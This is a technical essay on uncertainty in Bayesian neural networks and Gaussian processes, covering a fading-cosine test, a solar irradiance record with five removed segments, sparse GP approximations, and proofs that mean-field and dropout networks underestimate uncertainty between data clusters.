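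The differences in RMSE are small, and a simple comparison suggests that no model did well at the edges. Suppose a method predicts the curve exactly between −2 and 2 and predicts zero everywhere else. If the test targets include noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its RMSE is 0.146, between those of VIP and the GP. If the test targets are noise-free, its RMSE is 0.106, lower than those of all three models. The paper writes the noise as N(0, 0.1). If 0.1 is the variance, the noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.32, so an RMSE of 0.14 would be possible only against noise-free targets. A model with errors like these needs wide error bars at the edges, and VIP's NLL is good evidence that it came closest to having them.

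### A dropout network that drops almost nothing

The dropout network had a handicap that has little to do with its architecture. Ma and colleagues give its dropout rate as 0.99. If that were the probability of dropping a unit, all ten units of a hidden layer would be dropped in about 90% of passes, and the network could hardly have fitted a curve. The figure is more likely the probability of keeping a unit. That would make the dropout rate 0.01, which is in line with the rates of 0.005 and 0.0005 that they used on other data.

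If each unit is kept with probability 0.99 and dropout applies to both hidden layers, 82% of passes use the complete network and return the same prediction. The variance formula for dropout has a factor p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 here and 0.25 at a dropout rate of one half, so the variance here is 25 times smaller for the same weights. A network trained at the higher rate would have different weights, so its error bars need not be five times as wide, but a network that drops 1% of its units can represent little uncertainty anywhere.

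Regularisation could have compensated by changing the weights, but the penalty on large weights was almost zero. The usual dropout formula makes this penalty proportional to the square of a prior length-scale, which was set to 0.001. The dropout network was overconfident in this test, but a network with a dropout rate tuned on held-out data might have behaved differently.

### Was the GP overfitted?

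Ma and colleagues concede that the GP "slightly overfits". They tried smoother kernel settings chosen by hand, but these raised the RMSE and lowered the test likelihood, so they kept the settings that maximised the marginal likelihood.

This is a fair answer to the charge that they had simply fitted the GP badly. But it covers only the settings of one kernel, and that kernel suits the curve poorly. In terms of the distance d = |x − x′|, a sum of a squared-exponential and a periodic part has the form

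k(d) = s₁² exp(−d² / 2ℓ₁²) + s₂² exp(−2 sin²(πd/p) / ℓ₂²).

The second part describes a pattern that repeats exactly, without end, with period p. Once the many observations near the centre have fixed that pattern, the GP's uncertainty about it is just as small at x = 3, where there are almost no data. Only the first part can become more uncertain there. But the true wave fades, with crests about 1.00, 0.45 and 0.29 high at x = 0, 1.24 and 2.5. The squared-exponential part has to correct for the difference, and it can do this only where there are observations. One would therefore expect such a model to have narrow error bars around a wrong mean near |x| = 2.5, but this is a conjecture because the paper does not give the fitted settings.

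The test does not include a kernel that multiplies the two parts instead of adding them, which is a standard choice for waves that change shape. Multiplying them would let the pattern change with distance. Correlations between the centre and the edges would then fade, so the error bars would widen again towards the prior.

The curve also has a sharp corner at x = 0, where its slope jumps from 1 to −1. A squared-exponential kernel assumes very smooth functions and applies the same length-scale everywhere. Because the observations are densest around the corner, it may have led to a shorter fitted length-scale, which would let the fitted curve follow the noise at the edges. If so, a smoother setting would improve the fit at the edges but worsen it at the centre, which could explain why the hand-picked settings scored worse overall. A BNN prior has no single length-scale and can be smoother in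 one region than in another.

### What the marginal likelihood does with a flexible kernel

Maximising the marginal likelihood is often presented as a protection against overfitting because the formula, given earlier, combines a term for the fit to the data with a term, −½ log |K + σ²I|, that penalises complexity. A kernel that allows many different functions spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to the one observed. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters*, a 2022 paper on choosing kernel settings, calls this an automatic Occam's razor, but warns that the protection is incomplete because choosing a single best setting ignores uncertainty about the settings. It instead samples many plausible settings with HMC and averages their predictions. Where these predictions differ, as they might at the edges of the cosine data, averaging widens the error bars.

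The GP in the cosine test has six settings: two variances, two length-scales, the period and the noise. With 300 observations, six settings leave little room for overfitting, which is another reason to suspect the form of the kernel. Deep kernel learning has far more settings, because it passes the inputs through a neural network before the kernel compares them and treats every weight as a kernel setting. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) found that training such a model by marginal likelihood can overfit worse than ordinary neural network training, and that a fully Bayesian treatment of the weights avoided the problem.

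Researchers disagree about the reason. K + σ²I can be written as s²C, where s² is an overall scale and C holds everything else. For any C, the best scale is s² = yᵀC⁻¹y / n, which makes the data-fit term exactly −n/2. One argument is that, because the data-fit term is then constant, training can improve only the complexity term, most easily by making the function's values at the training inputs strongly correlated. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) objects that this would apply to virtually any popular kernel. Squared-exponential GPs would then end up with huge length-scales and look almost like straight lines, which they do not in practice.

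The algebra supports the objection. The complexity term includes the scale s², which depends on the data through yᵀC⁻¹y. If C makes two function values almost identical but the observations differ, yᵀC⁻¹y grows and so does the penalty. A kernel with one length-scale cannot avoid this increase, but a kernel with hundreds of settings might, by correlating only inputs whose observed values happen to be similar. The objection therefore does not remove the danger for very flexible kernels. The *Response* accepts that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to generalisation, and suggests a conditional version, which scores the model on part of the data after conditioning on the rest.

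### Tuning 282 numbers on 300 observations

VIP is a GP with a very flexible kernel. Ma and colleagues tuned the prior of each weight separately. A network with layers of 1, 10, 10 and 1 units has 141 weights and biases, so if each has its own prior mean and variance, VIP has 282 prior parameters to tune, while the GP it is compared with has six. The observations already influence all 282 before VIP conditions on them.

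In the extreme case, each prior mean would move to the value that ordinary training finds, and each prior variance would shrink towards zero. All 20 functions would then be nearly identical, the average m would be an ordinary trained network, and the error bars would almost disappear everywhere. The marginal likelihood does not necessarily prevent this, because a prior concentrated on one function that fits well gives the observed data a high probability.

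*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) contains an experiment close to this case. The experiment generated 100 evenly spaced points from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel and fitted two models to the first 50 using the marginal likelihood. One was a GP with a constant mean, which extrapolated imperfectly but with reasonable error bars. The other had the same type of kernel, but its mean function was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. It fitted the 50 points closely but extrapolated wrongly and very confidently. VIP's average m is also the output of networks tuned this way, though its networks are smaller.

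VIP's error bars did widen on the cosine data, so the tuning cannot have gone to that extreme, but it still makes the comparison uneven. Ortega and colleagues note that a prior optimised on the observed targets adapts to the data, which can be useful as long as one doesn't mistake the result for inference under the original prior. Ma and colleagues knew that the choice of prior parameters could matter. They describe two ways to restrain the tuning, a further prior on those parameters and a penalty on settings with too high a marginal likelihood, but report using such restrained estimates only in two other experiments.

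The comparison between VIP and the dropout network is also uneven because VIP's predicted mean comes from a much larger network, despite their identical architectures. That mean is a weighted sum of 20 networks with ten units per hidden layer, which is equivalent to one network with 200 units per hidden layer. Most of the larger network's weights are random draws, but the coefficients that combine the 20 networks are fitted to the data.

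### What twenty functions lose

Twenty draws also give only a rough estimate of the BNN's covariance. If function values are Gaussian under the prior, a variance estimated from 20 draws has a standard error of about 32%. Two inputs with independent function values will typically have an estimated correlation of about 0.23, positive or negative. When such chance correlations link the centre to the edges, observations at the centre appear informative about the edges.

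The low rank adds to this. For any linear model with 19 independent directions, the epistemic variance at the 300 training inputs averages at most 19/300 of the noise variance, or about 6%, excluding the constant that VIP adds at x = x′. If the observations in the crowded centre determine the model along all 19 directions, they determine the function everywhere, including at x = 3. The full BNN prior, by contrast, contains many functions that agree at the centre and differ at the edges.

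Ortega and colleagues measured the loss for a BNN with the same layer sizes and untuned standard normal priors. They compared VIP's prior, built from 20 functions, with the BNN prior at 301 inputs from −5 to 5. The relative difference between the covariance matrices was 37%. It was 6% between two independent samples of 2,048 functions from the BNN, so sampling error explains little of the gap. The distributions of function values differed most away from the centre. Raising the number of functions from 20 to 256 reduced one measure of distance between the two priors from 0.253 to 0.100. The same measure gave 0.064 for two samples from the BNN.

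VIP's smooth error bars in the cosine test thus come from this particular tuned, low-rank GP. They may resemble those of the BNN's exact posterior, but the test has no HMC run to check that. In later forecasting experiments, Ortega and colleagues found that VIP with 20 functions was badly overconfident.

### One draw of the data

On average, fewer than two training inputs fall beyond |x| = 2.5 on each side, and in more than a quarter of data sets drawn this way, at least one side would have none. Whether a model looks overconfident near |x| = 2.5 can therefore depend on the noise in one or two points.

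The paper reports spreads of ±0.01 for the NLL of VIP and of the dropout network, and ±0.00 for the GP. These spreads probably come from repeated training on the same 300 observations, because an exact GP refitted to a newly drawn data set would be unlikely to give the same NLL to two decimal places. If so, they don't show how the ranking would change with another draw. Ma and colleagues released code for VIP, but it runs on one of the standard regression data sets, so anyone repeating the cosine test has to reconstruct it.

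*Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks* (2022) later compared BNN methods on four one-dimensional problems that vary the curve and the location of the data. Training inputs cover the whole range evenly in one problem and leave out the middle quarter in another. In a third, 80 inputs lie in two outer regions and two lie in between. The fourth takes its curve from a randomly initialised network with 20,501 parameters. A method that happens to suit one fading cosine has less of an advantage across the four problems. Ma and colleagues' second test used real data, a record of solar irradiance with five stretches removed.

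## A solar irradiance record with five missing segments

Ma and colleagues took this task from Gal and Turner (2015), who built it in *Improving the Gaussian Process Sparse Spectrum Approximation* to compare the exact GP with approximations that need less computation. The data are a reconstruction of solar irradiance, the power of sunlight per square metre arriving at Earth, with about 390 yearly values from the early 17th century onwards. Irradiance rises and falls with the sunspot cycle, which lasts about 11 years, and it also drifts over longer periods. Gal and Turner divided the values by their standard deviation, removed five segments of 20 values each, about a quarter of the record, and used each method to predict the missing values from the rest. Each gap is almost two sunspot cycles long.

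Satellites have measured total irradiance only since the late 1970s, so most of the values in the record come from a model. One stretch is flat, probably because it falls in the Maunder minimum, a 17th-century period with very few sunspots. *Solar total and spectral irradiance reconstruction over the last 9000 years* (2018) states that its reconstructed magnetic flux drops to zero there only for lack of information, and that the Sun was not necessarily inactive. A method that confidently predicts a constant in this period may therefore score well by matching a feature of the reconstruction.

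### Inducing points

An exact GP can easily handle 390 values, so this record is convenient for checking the sparse GPs used on larger data sets. The most common kind summarises the data by the function's values u at M inducing inputs, where M is much smaller than the number of observations N. Computing time then grows with NM² instead of N³. Michalis Titsias introduced the variational version in 2009, and James Hensman and colleagues extended it to very large data sets in 2013. In this version, u has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance S, and training chooses the inducing inputs, μ, S and the kernel settings to maximise an ELBO.

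To predict at x, the model treats u as if it were data and then allows for the uncertainty in u. Let Kᵤ be the matrix of kernel values between the inducing inputs, and kᵤ the vector of kernel values between x and each of them. The epistemic variance is

v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵤᵀKᵤ⁻¹kᵤ + kᵤᵀKᵤ⁻¹ S Kᵤ⁻¹kᵤ.

The first term is the prior variance. The second subtracts the variance that knowing u exactly would explain, and the third adds some of it back because u is uncertain. With a squared-exponential kernel, every entry of kᵤ goes to zero as x moves away from the inducing inputs, so the last two terms vanish whatever S is, and the variance returns to its prior value.

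With a single inducing input, a prior variance and length-scale of 1, and S = 0.01, the formula gives a variance of 1 − 0.99 exp(−d²) at distance d from that input. The variance is 0.01 at the inducing input, 0.64 one length-scale away and 0.98 two away. Training can make such a model overconfident in a distant region only by changing the kernel, for example by increasing the length-scale.

This safeguard depends on distance from the inducing inputs, which may differ from distance from the observations. If a group of observations has no inducing input nearby, the error bars will be wide there too. An inducing input in the middle of a wide gap does not make the error bars there too narrow, because no observation provides much information about the function there and the best S leaves its variance close to the prior variance.

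### A finite set of sine waves

Gal and Turner were mainly interested in another kind of approximation, which builds the function out of waves:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ cos(2πwⱼx + bⱼ).

Each wave has an amplitude aⱼ, a frequency wⱼ and a phase bⱼ. Any kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs is an average of cosines over some distribution of frequencies, so a finite set of frequencies can approximate it. The method of random projections draws the frequencies at random and keeps them fixed, while the sparse spectrum GP adjusts them to fit the data.

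A cosine never fades, which changes what happens in a gap. Suppose the model contains a single known frequency, with one sine and one cosine whose amplitudes have prior variance 1. After N observations spread evenly over whole cycles, with noise variance σ², the epistemic variance is

1 / (1 + N/2σ²)

at every x. With 291 observations and σ² = 0.01 this is 0.00007, whether x lies among the observations, in a gap or a thousand years later. The data have fixed both amplitudes, and the model contains no other function that could differ in the gap.

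With more waves, the variance can rise in a gap because some combinations of waves nearly cancel at the observations and add up between them. Whether the variance rises depends on the number and spacing of the frequencies. Fifty frequencies have at most 100 amplitudes (a sine and a cosine for each), and 291 observations may well determine them all. With 500 frequencies there are more amplitudes than observations, so the data cannot determine them all.

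Gal and Turner proposed a variational sparse spectrum GP, which makes the frequencies uncertain as well. If a frequency has a Gaussian distribution with mean w and standard deviation s, the average wave around a centre z is

exp(−2π²s²(x − z)²) cos(2πw(x − z) + b).

For s = 0.005 cycles per year, the height of the predicted wave falls to 60% at a distance of 32 years. The wave fades as its phase becomes less certain, and this uncertainty adds to the variance. If the data determine a frequency very precisely, however, the wave hardly fades and the error bars can stay narrow across a gap. Gal and Turner point out that their method can also be seen as variational inference in a BNN with one hidden layer of units that compute cosines.

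### Which methods filled the gaps

Every method used one squared-exponential kernel whose length-scale started at 1. The approximations used 50 inducing points or frequencies, except for a second run of random projections, which used 500 frequencies and fixed kernel settings.

| Method | Final length-scale | RMSE on the observed values | RMSE in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational sparse spectrum GP | 3 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
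| Exact GP | 4 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Sparse pseudo-input GP (inducing points) | 5 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Sparse spectrum GP | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Random projections, 50 frequencies | 1.66 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Random projections, 500 frequencies | 1 (fixed) | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The targets have a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting their average would give an RMSE of about 1. The run with 500 random frequencies followed the observed values most closely and did worst in the gaps. According to Gal and Turner, the sparse spectrum GP and random projections overfitted by using high frequencies with high confidence. The inducing-point GP underfitted, although it was accurate where it had many inducing inputs, such as in the flat stretch. Gal and Turner reported no NLL, so they judged the error bars from the plots.

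Their own method had a lower RMSE than the exact GP it was meant to approximate, which is possible because RMSE measures distance from the data, not from the exact posterior. The method's error bars were wider than the exact GP's over most of the record but narrower in the gaps.

The exact GP's large errors in the gaps result from its length-scale. If the inputs are in years, the middle of a gap is 10.5 years from the nearest observation on either side, and a length-scale of 4 gives a prior correlation of only 0.03 over that distance. The mean therefore returns most of the way to the overall average, and the error bars widen most of the way to their prior width.

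*Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016) repeated the experiment with a Matérn-5/2 kernel, which allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential. The sparse spectrum GP again overfitted. It predicted one gap around 1930 well, but around 1630 none of the hidden values fell inside its 95% intervals. Random projections with 500 frequencies had the wrong mean, but their error bars in the gaps were about as wide as the exact GP's. This run also optimised the kernel settings, which may explain why the error bars looked better than in Gal and Turner's plots.

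### Smooth curves and noise estimates

The same repetition included a variational sparse GP with 50 inducing points, which also fitted a long length-scale and missed much of the detail. Its ELBO is the log probability of the data under the approximate kernel, minus a penalty for each observation. The penalty is the variance that would remain at that observation if u, the function values at the inducing points, were known exactly, divided by 2σ².

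Fifty inducing inputs spread evenly over 390 years are about eight years apart. With a prior variance of 1, a length-scale of 4 years and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, conditioning on the function values at two neighbouring inducing inputs leaves a variance of 0.35 halfway between them. An observation there subtracts about 18 from the ELBO. With a length-scale of 8 years, the remaining variance is 0.03 and the penalty is only 1.5. A larger noise variance σ² also reduces the penalty. With too few inducing points, maximising the ELBO therefore tends to produce a smoother curve and attribute part of the solar cycle to noise.

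An older sparse method, the fully independent training conditional (FITC), errs in the other direction. It adds the remaining variance to the noise of each observation instead of subtracting a penalty. In *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016) fitted FITC and the variational method, each with eight inducing inputs, to 100 observations from a standard one-dimensional data set. The exact GP estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.274, and the variational method reproduced its predictions almost exactly, but FITC reduced the noise to practically zero. FITC's extra variance vanishes at an inducing input and grows with distance from it, so the method can place inducing inputs beside observations that happen to lie near the mean and explain the others by the extra variance.

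More inducing points do not necessarily correct this. Bauer and colleagues started FITC and the variational method with an inducing input at every observation, where both match the exact GP and have a negative log marginal likelihood of 33.89. The variational method stayed at that solution, but FITC moved away from it by placing inducing inputs on top of one another, which lowered its objective to 28.39.

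The variational method's overestimated noise widens its error bars everywhere, while its longer length-scale narrows them in the gaps. FITC's underestimated noise matters most near inducing inputs, where nothing else offsets it. The choice between the methods is less clear for prediction than for fitting. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) describes the variational bound as more robust for choosing kernel settings, but cites earlier studies that found FITC's predictive distribution more accurate.

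### Dropout and VIP on the same gaps

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) was the first paper to apply a neural network to this task. In an appendix, it trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers and used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty. The network and a squared-exponential GP both interpolated well and had wider error bars in the gaps. However, the network's error bars were too narrow for their stated 95% level, and the GP's were too wide.

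Ma and colleagues later compared dropout with an exact GP, a variational sparse GP and VIP, their method of turning random networks into a GP. They also standardised the targets. The last column again gives the lowest NLL that error bars of constant width could achieve at each RMSE.

| Method | RMSE | NLL | Lowest NLL with constant width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 0.28 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Dropout network | 0.29 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.18 |
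| Sparse GP | 0.55 ± 0.08 | 0.56 ± 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Exact GP | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

VIP did best on both measures. The two GPs fitted the training data closely and with high confidence, but predicted the gaps poorly. Ma and colleagues judged that dropout understated its uncertainty over much of the record. Dropout also predicted the wrong level for a constant stretch around x = −150 (the mid-17th century, if x counts years from the centre of the record). VIP predicted that level correctly and confidently.

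VIP has a better NLL than the exact GP because its errors are smaller, not because its error bars are better. With error bars of constant width, the difference in RMSE would put VIP 0.84 ahead, but its actual lead is 0.75. Both GPs gained more than VIP did from varying the width of their error bars. The five missing segments are equally long, so a GP with one length-scale gives them nearly the same error bars, narrow at the edges and wide in the middle, and that pattern evidently suited the errors. The dropout network was the only method that would have scored better with constant error bars.

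VIP and the dropout network made nearly the same errors, so this comparison is informative about uncertainty. But Ma and colleagues changed only the training schedule from their cosine test, so they kept a dropout rate that probably removed only 1% of the units. The five-layer network was also overconfident, which suggests that the dropout rate was not the only cause.

Researchers still apply Bayesian deep learning to solar records. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to reconstruct extreme ultraviolet irradiance for 1950 to 1960 in *Reconstruction of Solar EUV Irradiance Using CaII K Images and SOHO/SEM Data*. Their network uses images of the Sun taken in those years, which give it much more information than the values on either side of a gap would.

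### How far the GP result can be trusted

Ma and colleagues write that their GP predictions reproduce those of Gal and Turner, but the numbers do not match. The exact GP's RMSE is 0.65 in one paper and 0.50 in the other, although both divided the targets by their standard deviation. The sparse GP has 100 inducing points in one and 50 in the other. The sparse GP's spread of 0.08 suggests that Ma and colleagues ran it several times. They may have refitted the models and got different kernel settings.

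Even at 0.50, the exact GP would be well behind VIP, as would Gal and Turner's best method at 0.41, which Ma and colleagues left out, so the discrepancy does not change the ranking by RMSE. The ranking supports a narrower claim than "BNNs interpolate better than GPs", because VIP is itself a GP. The comparison is between its flexible, heavily tuned kernel and one with a single length-scale and no period. Neither paper reports a simple baseline, such as a straight line across each gap, so it is unclear how much of VIP's advantage comes from predicting the cycle and how much from getting the average level right.

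The squared-exponential kernel can also fit this record in two ways. In Gal and Turner's experiment, the exact GP learned a length-scale of 4 and followed the cycle closely. In *Spectrum Gaussian Processes Based On Tunable Basis Functions* (2021), an exact GP with the same kind of kernel produced a curve too smooth to follow the cycle. A plausible explanation is that the marginal likelihood has more than one peak, one where the model treats the cycle as signal and another where it treats it as noise. The optimiser's starting point would then determine how the model fills the gaps.

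### What a kernel assumes about an 11-year cycle

A kernel can include a period. The spectral mixture kernel adds up terms of the form

s² exp(−d² / 2L²) cos(2πd / p),

where p is the period and L sets how long the pattern keeps its timing. If L is infinite, a single term is a pure cosine that repeats forever. The table compares the correlations that three kernels assume between values a given number of years apart, with illustrative settings.

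| Years apart | Squared-exponential, ℓ = 4 | Cosine, p = 11 | Fading cosine, p = 11, L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.39 | −1 | −0.98 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 22 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 110 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |

The squared-exponential kernel assumes a positive correlation between points half a cycle apart, even though a peak should be followed by a trough at that distance. It assumes almost no correlation between points a full cycle apart. The two periodic kernels can continue the cycle across a 20-year gap, and their error bars there are narrower. How much narrower depends on whether the assumption of a repeating cycle holds.

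The solar cycle varies in length and height. If the true cycles lasted 10.5 years, a model with a fixed period of 11 years would be off by half a cycle after 11 cycles, and would predict troughs where the peaks are. A pure cosine kernel allows no such drift, so its error bars would stay narrow despite this error. A finite L lets the timing change gradually. However, each term still assumes the same typical height throughout the record, which the flat stretch in the 17th century contradicts.

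*Harmonizable mixture kernels with variational Fourier features* (2018) tested this with sparse GPs and 50 inducing points. The squared-exponential kernel missed the cycle. The spectral mixture kernel fitted the training data well but got the frequencies wrong in the first and fourth gaps. A kernel whose frequencies and heights can change over time fitted the first and last gaps well. *Learning spectrograms with convolutional spectral kernels* (2019) also found that the spectral mixture kernel learned one set of frequencies for the whole record, while the paper's own kernel let them vary. So knowing that a series has a cycle is not quite enough to choose its kernel.

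A second periodic term in the kernel can improve predictions of sunspot counts, which follow the same cycle as solar irradiance. *Spectrum Gaussian Processes Based On Tunable Basis Functions* trained GPs on 131 yearly counts between 1700 and 1962 and tested them on the missing years and the years after 1962 together. The exact GP had a normalised squared error of 0.40 with one term, a Matérn kernel multiplied by a cosine, and 0.22 with two terms of that form. With the same change, the error of a variational sparse GP with 100 inducing points rose from 0.41 to 0.61, so the benefit of the second term depended on the inference method.

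Networks can also be given the period, for example through an additional input. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) did this for the yearly cycle in carbon dioxide, but a BNN with ordinary weight-space variational inference still failed to learn the right pattern.

### Later tests of the record

Two later studies help separate the effect of the kernel from that of sparsity. With a Matérn-3/2 kernel and 60 inducing locations, *Doubly Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2020) found the usual variational sparse GP much less accurate than the exact GP. Its own sparse method came very close to the exact GP, but used three times as many inducing variables. *Spectrum Gaussian Processes Based On Tunable Basis Functions* used a squared-exponential kernel and 100 inducing points. Its variational sparse GP looked almost identical to the exact GP, and both missed the cycle. Switching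 to a Matérn-5/2 kernel greatly improved the exact GP. On this record, around 50 inducing points are too few, and at 100 the kernel matters more than sparsity.

*NOMU* (2021) tested a neural network trained to output its own uncertainty, using 194 training points and 197 test points, with five intervals that contained only test points. Its error bars were wide in those intervals and almost disappeared where training points were dense. This is the desired pattern, but a plot does not establish that the widths were right. The study also cites a different reconstruction than Gal and Turner used, so its results may not be comparable with theirs.

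A larger problem is that there are only five gaps. A model that mistimes the cycle will be wrong across most of a gap, and one gap near the flat stretch can strongly affect the scores. *Reconstruction of annual solar irradiance over the last three millennia* (2026) estimates yearly values from isotopes that cosmic rays produce, going back more than 2,500 years further than telescopic observations. With this longer record, anyone repeating the test could remove dozens of 20-year segments from both active and quiet periods and measure coverage for each gap.

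## Two clusters of data with a gap between them

The experiments on the cosine curve and the solar record had no near-exact posterior for the network, so they could not show whether poor error bars came from the prior or from the approximation. Foong and colleagues separated these two causes by using a problem small enough for HMC. Each data point has two inputs, and the points form two clusters around (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with none in between.

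The BNN was a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Biases had a prior variance of 1, and each weight had a prior variance of 16 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. The noise had a known standard deviation of 0.1. HMC drew 250,000 weight settings after 10,000 warm-up steps. MFVI and Monte Carlo dropout (with a dropout rate of 0.05) each trained for 100,000 steps on the full data set. The fourth method was exact inference in the limiting GP.

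HMC and the limiting GP gave almost indistinguishable predictions. Both were confident at the clusters and much less certain near the origin, in the middle of the gap. MFVI and dropout were as confident in the gap as near the data. Because HMC used the same prior and network, the approximations must have caused this overconfidence.

Foong and colleagues divided the GP's standard deviation by that of each approximation at 300 points along the diagonal between the clusters. A perfect approximation would give a ratio of 1 everywhere. For MFVI and dropout, the ratio was often around 10 in the gap and somewhat below 1 at the clusters, so both methods were overconfident in the gap and underconfident at the data. With a narrower prior (2 instead of 16), they were less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data.

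The term "in-between uncertainty", for the feature that MFVI and dropout lost here, comes from a workshop paper, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. One can see how exact inference produces it by giving the limiting GP a single observation at each cluster centre:

| Standard deviation of the function | At a cluster centre | At the origin |
|---|---|---|
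| Before the observations | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| After the observations | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The prior variance is lower at the origin than at the clusters. But the function's value at the origin has a correlation of 0.45 with its value at either cluster's centre, so the two observations together remove only 40% of the variance at the origin. More observations in each cluster would reduce that variance further, because they would also reveal the function's slope.

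### Why the dropout variance is convex

Foong and colleagues proved two theorems about networks with one hidden layer. The simpler one, Theorem 2 in their paper, states that the variance of a dropout network's prediction is a convex function of the input, provided the inputs themselves are never dropped. A convex function on a line segment is never larger than the larger of its values at the two ends, so if the variance is low at both clusters, it must also be low everywhere between them.

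The proof starts from the law of total variance. Let θ₁ stand for the weights and biases of the first layer. Then

V[f(x)] = E[ V[f(x) | θ₁] ] + V[ E[f(x) | θ₁] ].

The first term is the average variance that remains once θ₁ is known, and the second is the variance that θ₁ itself causes. Without dropout on the inputs, the first layer is fixed, so the second term is zero. For the first term, let aᵢ(x) be the weighted sum of inputs plus bias that enters hidden unit i, let wᵢ be the unit's outgoing weight and let b be the output bias. Since dropout acts on each unit independently, the variances simply add up:

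V[f(x) | θ₁] = Σᵢ V[wᵢ] ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + V[b].

The function ReLU(a)² is zero for a ≤ 0 and a² for a > 0, so it is convex in a. Each aᵢ is a linear function of x plus a constant, so ReLU(aᵢ(x))² is convex in x. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is also convex, which completes the proof.

The proof does not depend on the dropout rate, the number of units or the training. It would also hold if the outgoing weights had another distribution, as long as they were independent and had finite variance.

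A convex variance is a fault here because the variance of this network's exact posterior is not convex, as HMC and the limiting GP show. Convexity is not a fault in itself, since the exact variance in the earlier straight-line example is also convex.

### A bump made from three ReLUs

The proof breaks down if the outgoing weights are correlated, because the variance then includes a covariance for each pair of units, and these covariances can be negative. Three hidden units are enough to show the effect. Take

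f(x) = z ReLU(x + 1) − 2z ReLU(x) + z ReLU(x − 1),

where z is random with mean 0 and variance 1. The three units add up to a triangular bump of height z, which rises from zero at x = −1 to its peak at x = 0 and returns to zero at x = 1. Beyond that the three terms cancel. Now keep the variance of each weight (1, 4 and 1) but make the weights independent, as MFVI and dropout do:

| x | Variance with a shared z | Variance with independent weights |
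|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 26 |

With a shared z, the function is certain at −1 and 1 and uncertain in between, as it should be when there are data at those two points. At x = 1 the hidden units output 2, 1 and 0, so the first two contribute 2z and −2z, which cancel. If the weights are independent, these contributions do not reliably cancel, and their variances of 4 each add up to 8.

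If there are data at x = 1, MFVI has to remove this variance. Dividing all three weight variances by 800 would reduce the variance at 1 to 0.01, but also the variance at 0 to 0.00125. The correlations made the gap uncertain without disturbing the fit at its edges. Without them, any uncertainty the three weights add in the gap also appears at the data on the right.

The workshop paper tested this explanation with three ReLU networks on one-dimensional data in two clusters. The first used MFVI for all its weights. The second and third used point estimates in the first layer. For the output layer, the second used MFVI and the third used exact Bayesian linear regression, which retains the correlations between weights. The first two had convex variances. The third had greater uncertainty in the gap, even though its first layer was fixed. This is good evidence that the independence of the output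 weights caused the problem.

Correlations between layers also matter. A single unit w ReLU(x − k) passes through the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) whenever its kink k lies between them and w(1 − k) = 1. A kink at −0.5 with w = 0.67 and a kink at 0.5 with w = 2 therefore fit the data equally well. An exact posterior includes both, and their predictions differ in the gap. If k and w vary independently, however, a kink at −0.5 will sometimes occur with w = 2, and the function then reaches 3 at x = 1 instead of 1. In the workshop paper, Foong and colleagues use a similar example with two hidden units to explain why MFVI in practice switches off some hidden units and gives the rest almost no variance.

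### Random input weights

In MFVI, the first layer is random too, so the second term in the law of total variance no longer vanishes. The result for this case is Theorem 1. It covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer and an independent Gaussian for every weight and bias. Take a segment from p to q and a point r on it, and suppose that one of these conditions holds:

1. The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q.
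2. The segment crosses a coordinate plane (the set of points where one particular input is zero) at right angles, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q.

Then

V[f(r)] ≤ V[f(p)] + V[f(q)].

The first term in the law of total variance is convex for the same reason as before. The second equals Σᵢ mᵢ² V[ReLU(aᵢ(x))], where mᵢ is the mean of unit i's outgoing weight, and it need not be convex. For example, consider the unit ReLU(x + v), where v is a standard normal bias. When x is far below zero, the output is almost always zero, so v contributes almost no variance. When x is far above zero, the output is almost always x + v, so v contributes nearly all of its variance. The variance rises from 0.01 at x = −2 to 0.34 at 0, 0.75 at 1 and 0.96 at 2, then levels off at 1, which a convex function cannot do once it has risen.

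The proof therefore relies on a weaker property. Along the segments in the theorem, aᵢ is Gaussian, its mean changes linearly, and its variance is the same at equal distances on either side of the origin or plane. The variance of ReLU(aᵢ) is s²α(m/s), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of aᵢ and α is an increasing function, so the variance on the side where the mean increases is at least as high as at the mirror-image point on the other side. Foong and colleagues also show that it never falls moving outwards on that side. For each unit, the variance at r is then at most its variance at one of the two ends. That end is p for some units and q for others, so the theorem uses the sum of the two variances rather than the larger one.

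No bound smaller than the sum holds in general. For example, a network can add two units, ReLU(x + 0.5 + e₁) and ReLU(−x + 0.5 + e₂), whose biases have independent noise e₁ and e₂ with variance 0.01. At x = −1 and x = 1 only one unit is active, so the output variance is 0.01. At x = 0 both are active, and the variance is 0.02. MFVI can represent a little in-between uncertainty, but if the standard deviation is the same at both ends, the standard deviation in the middle can be at most 1.41 times as large.

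The diagonal between the two clusters passes through the origin, so the theorem applies to it. If a network's standard deviation is 0.1 at each cluster, it can be at most 0.14 at the origin. In the earlier GP calculation with one observation per cluster, the exact standard deviation there was 2.3, about 16 times as large.

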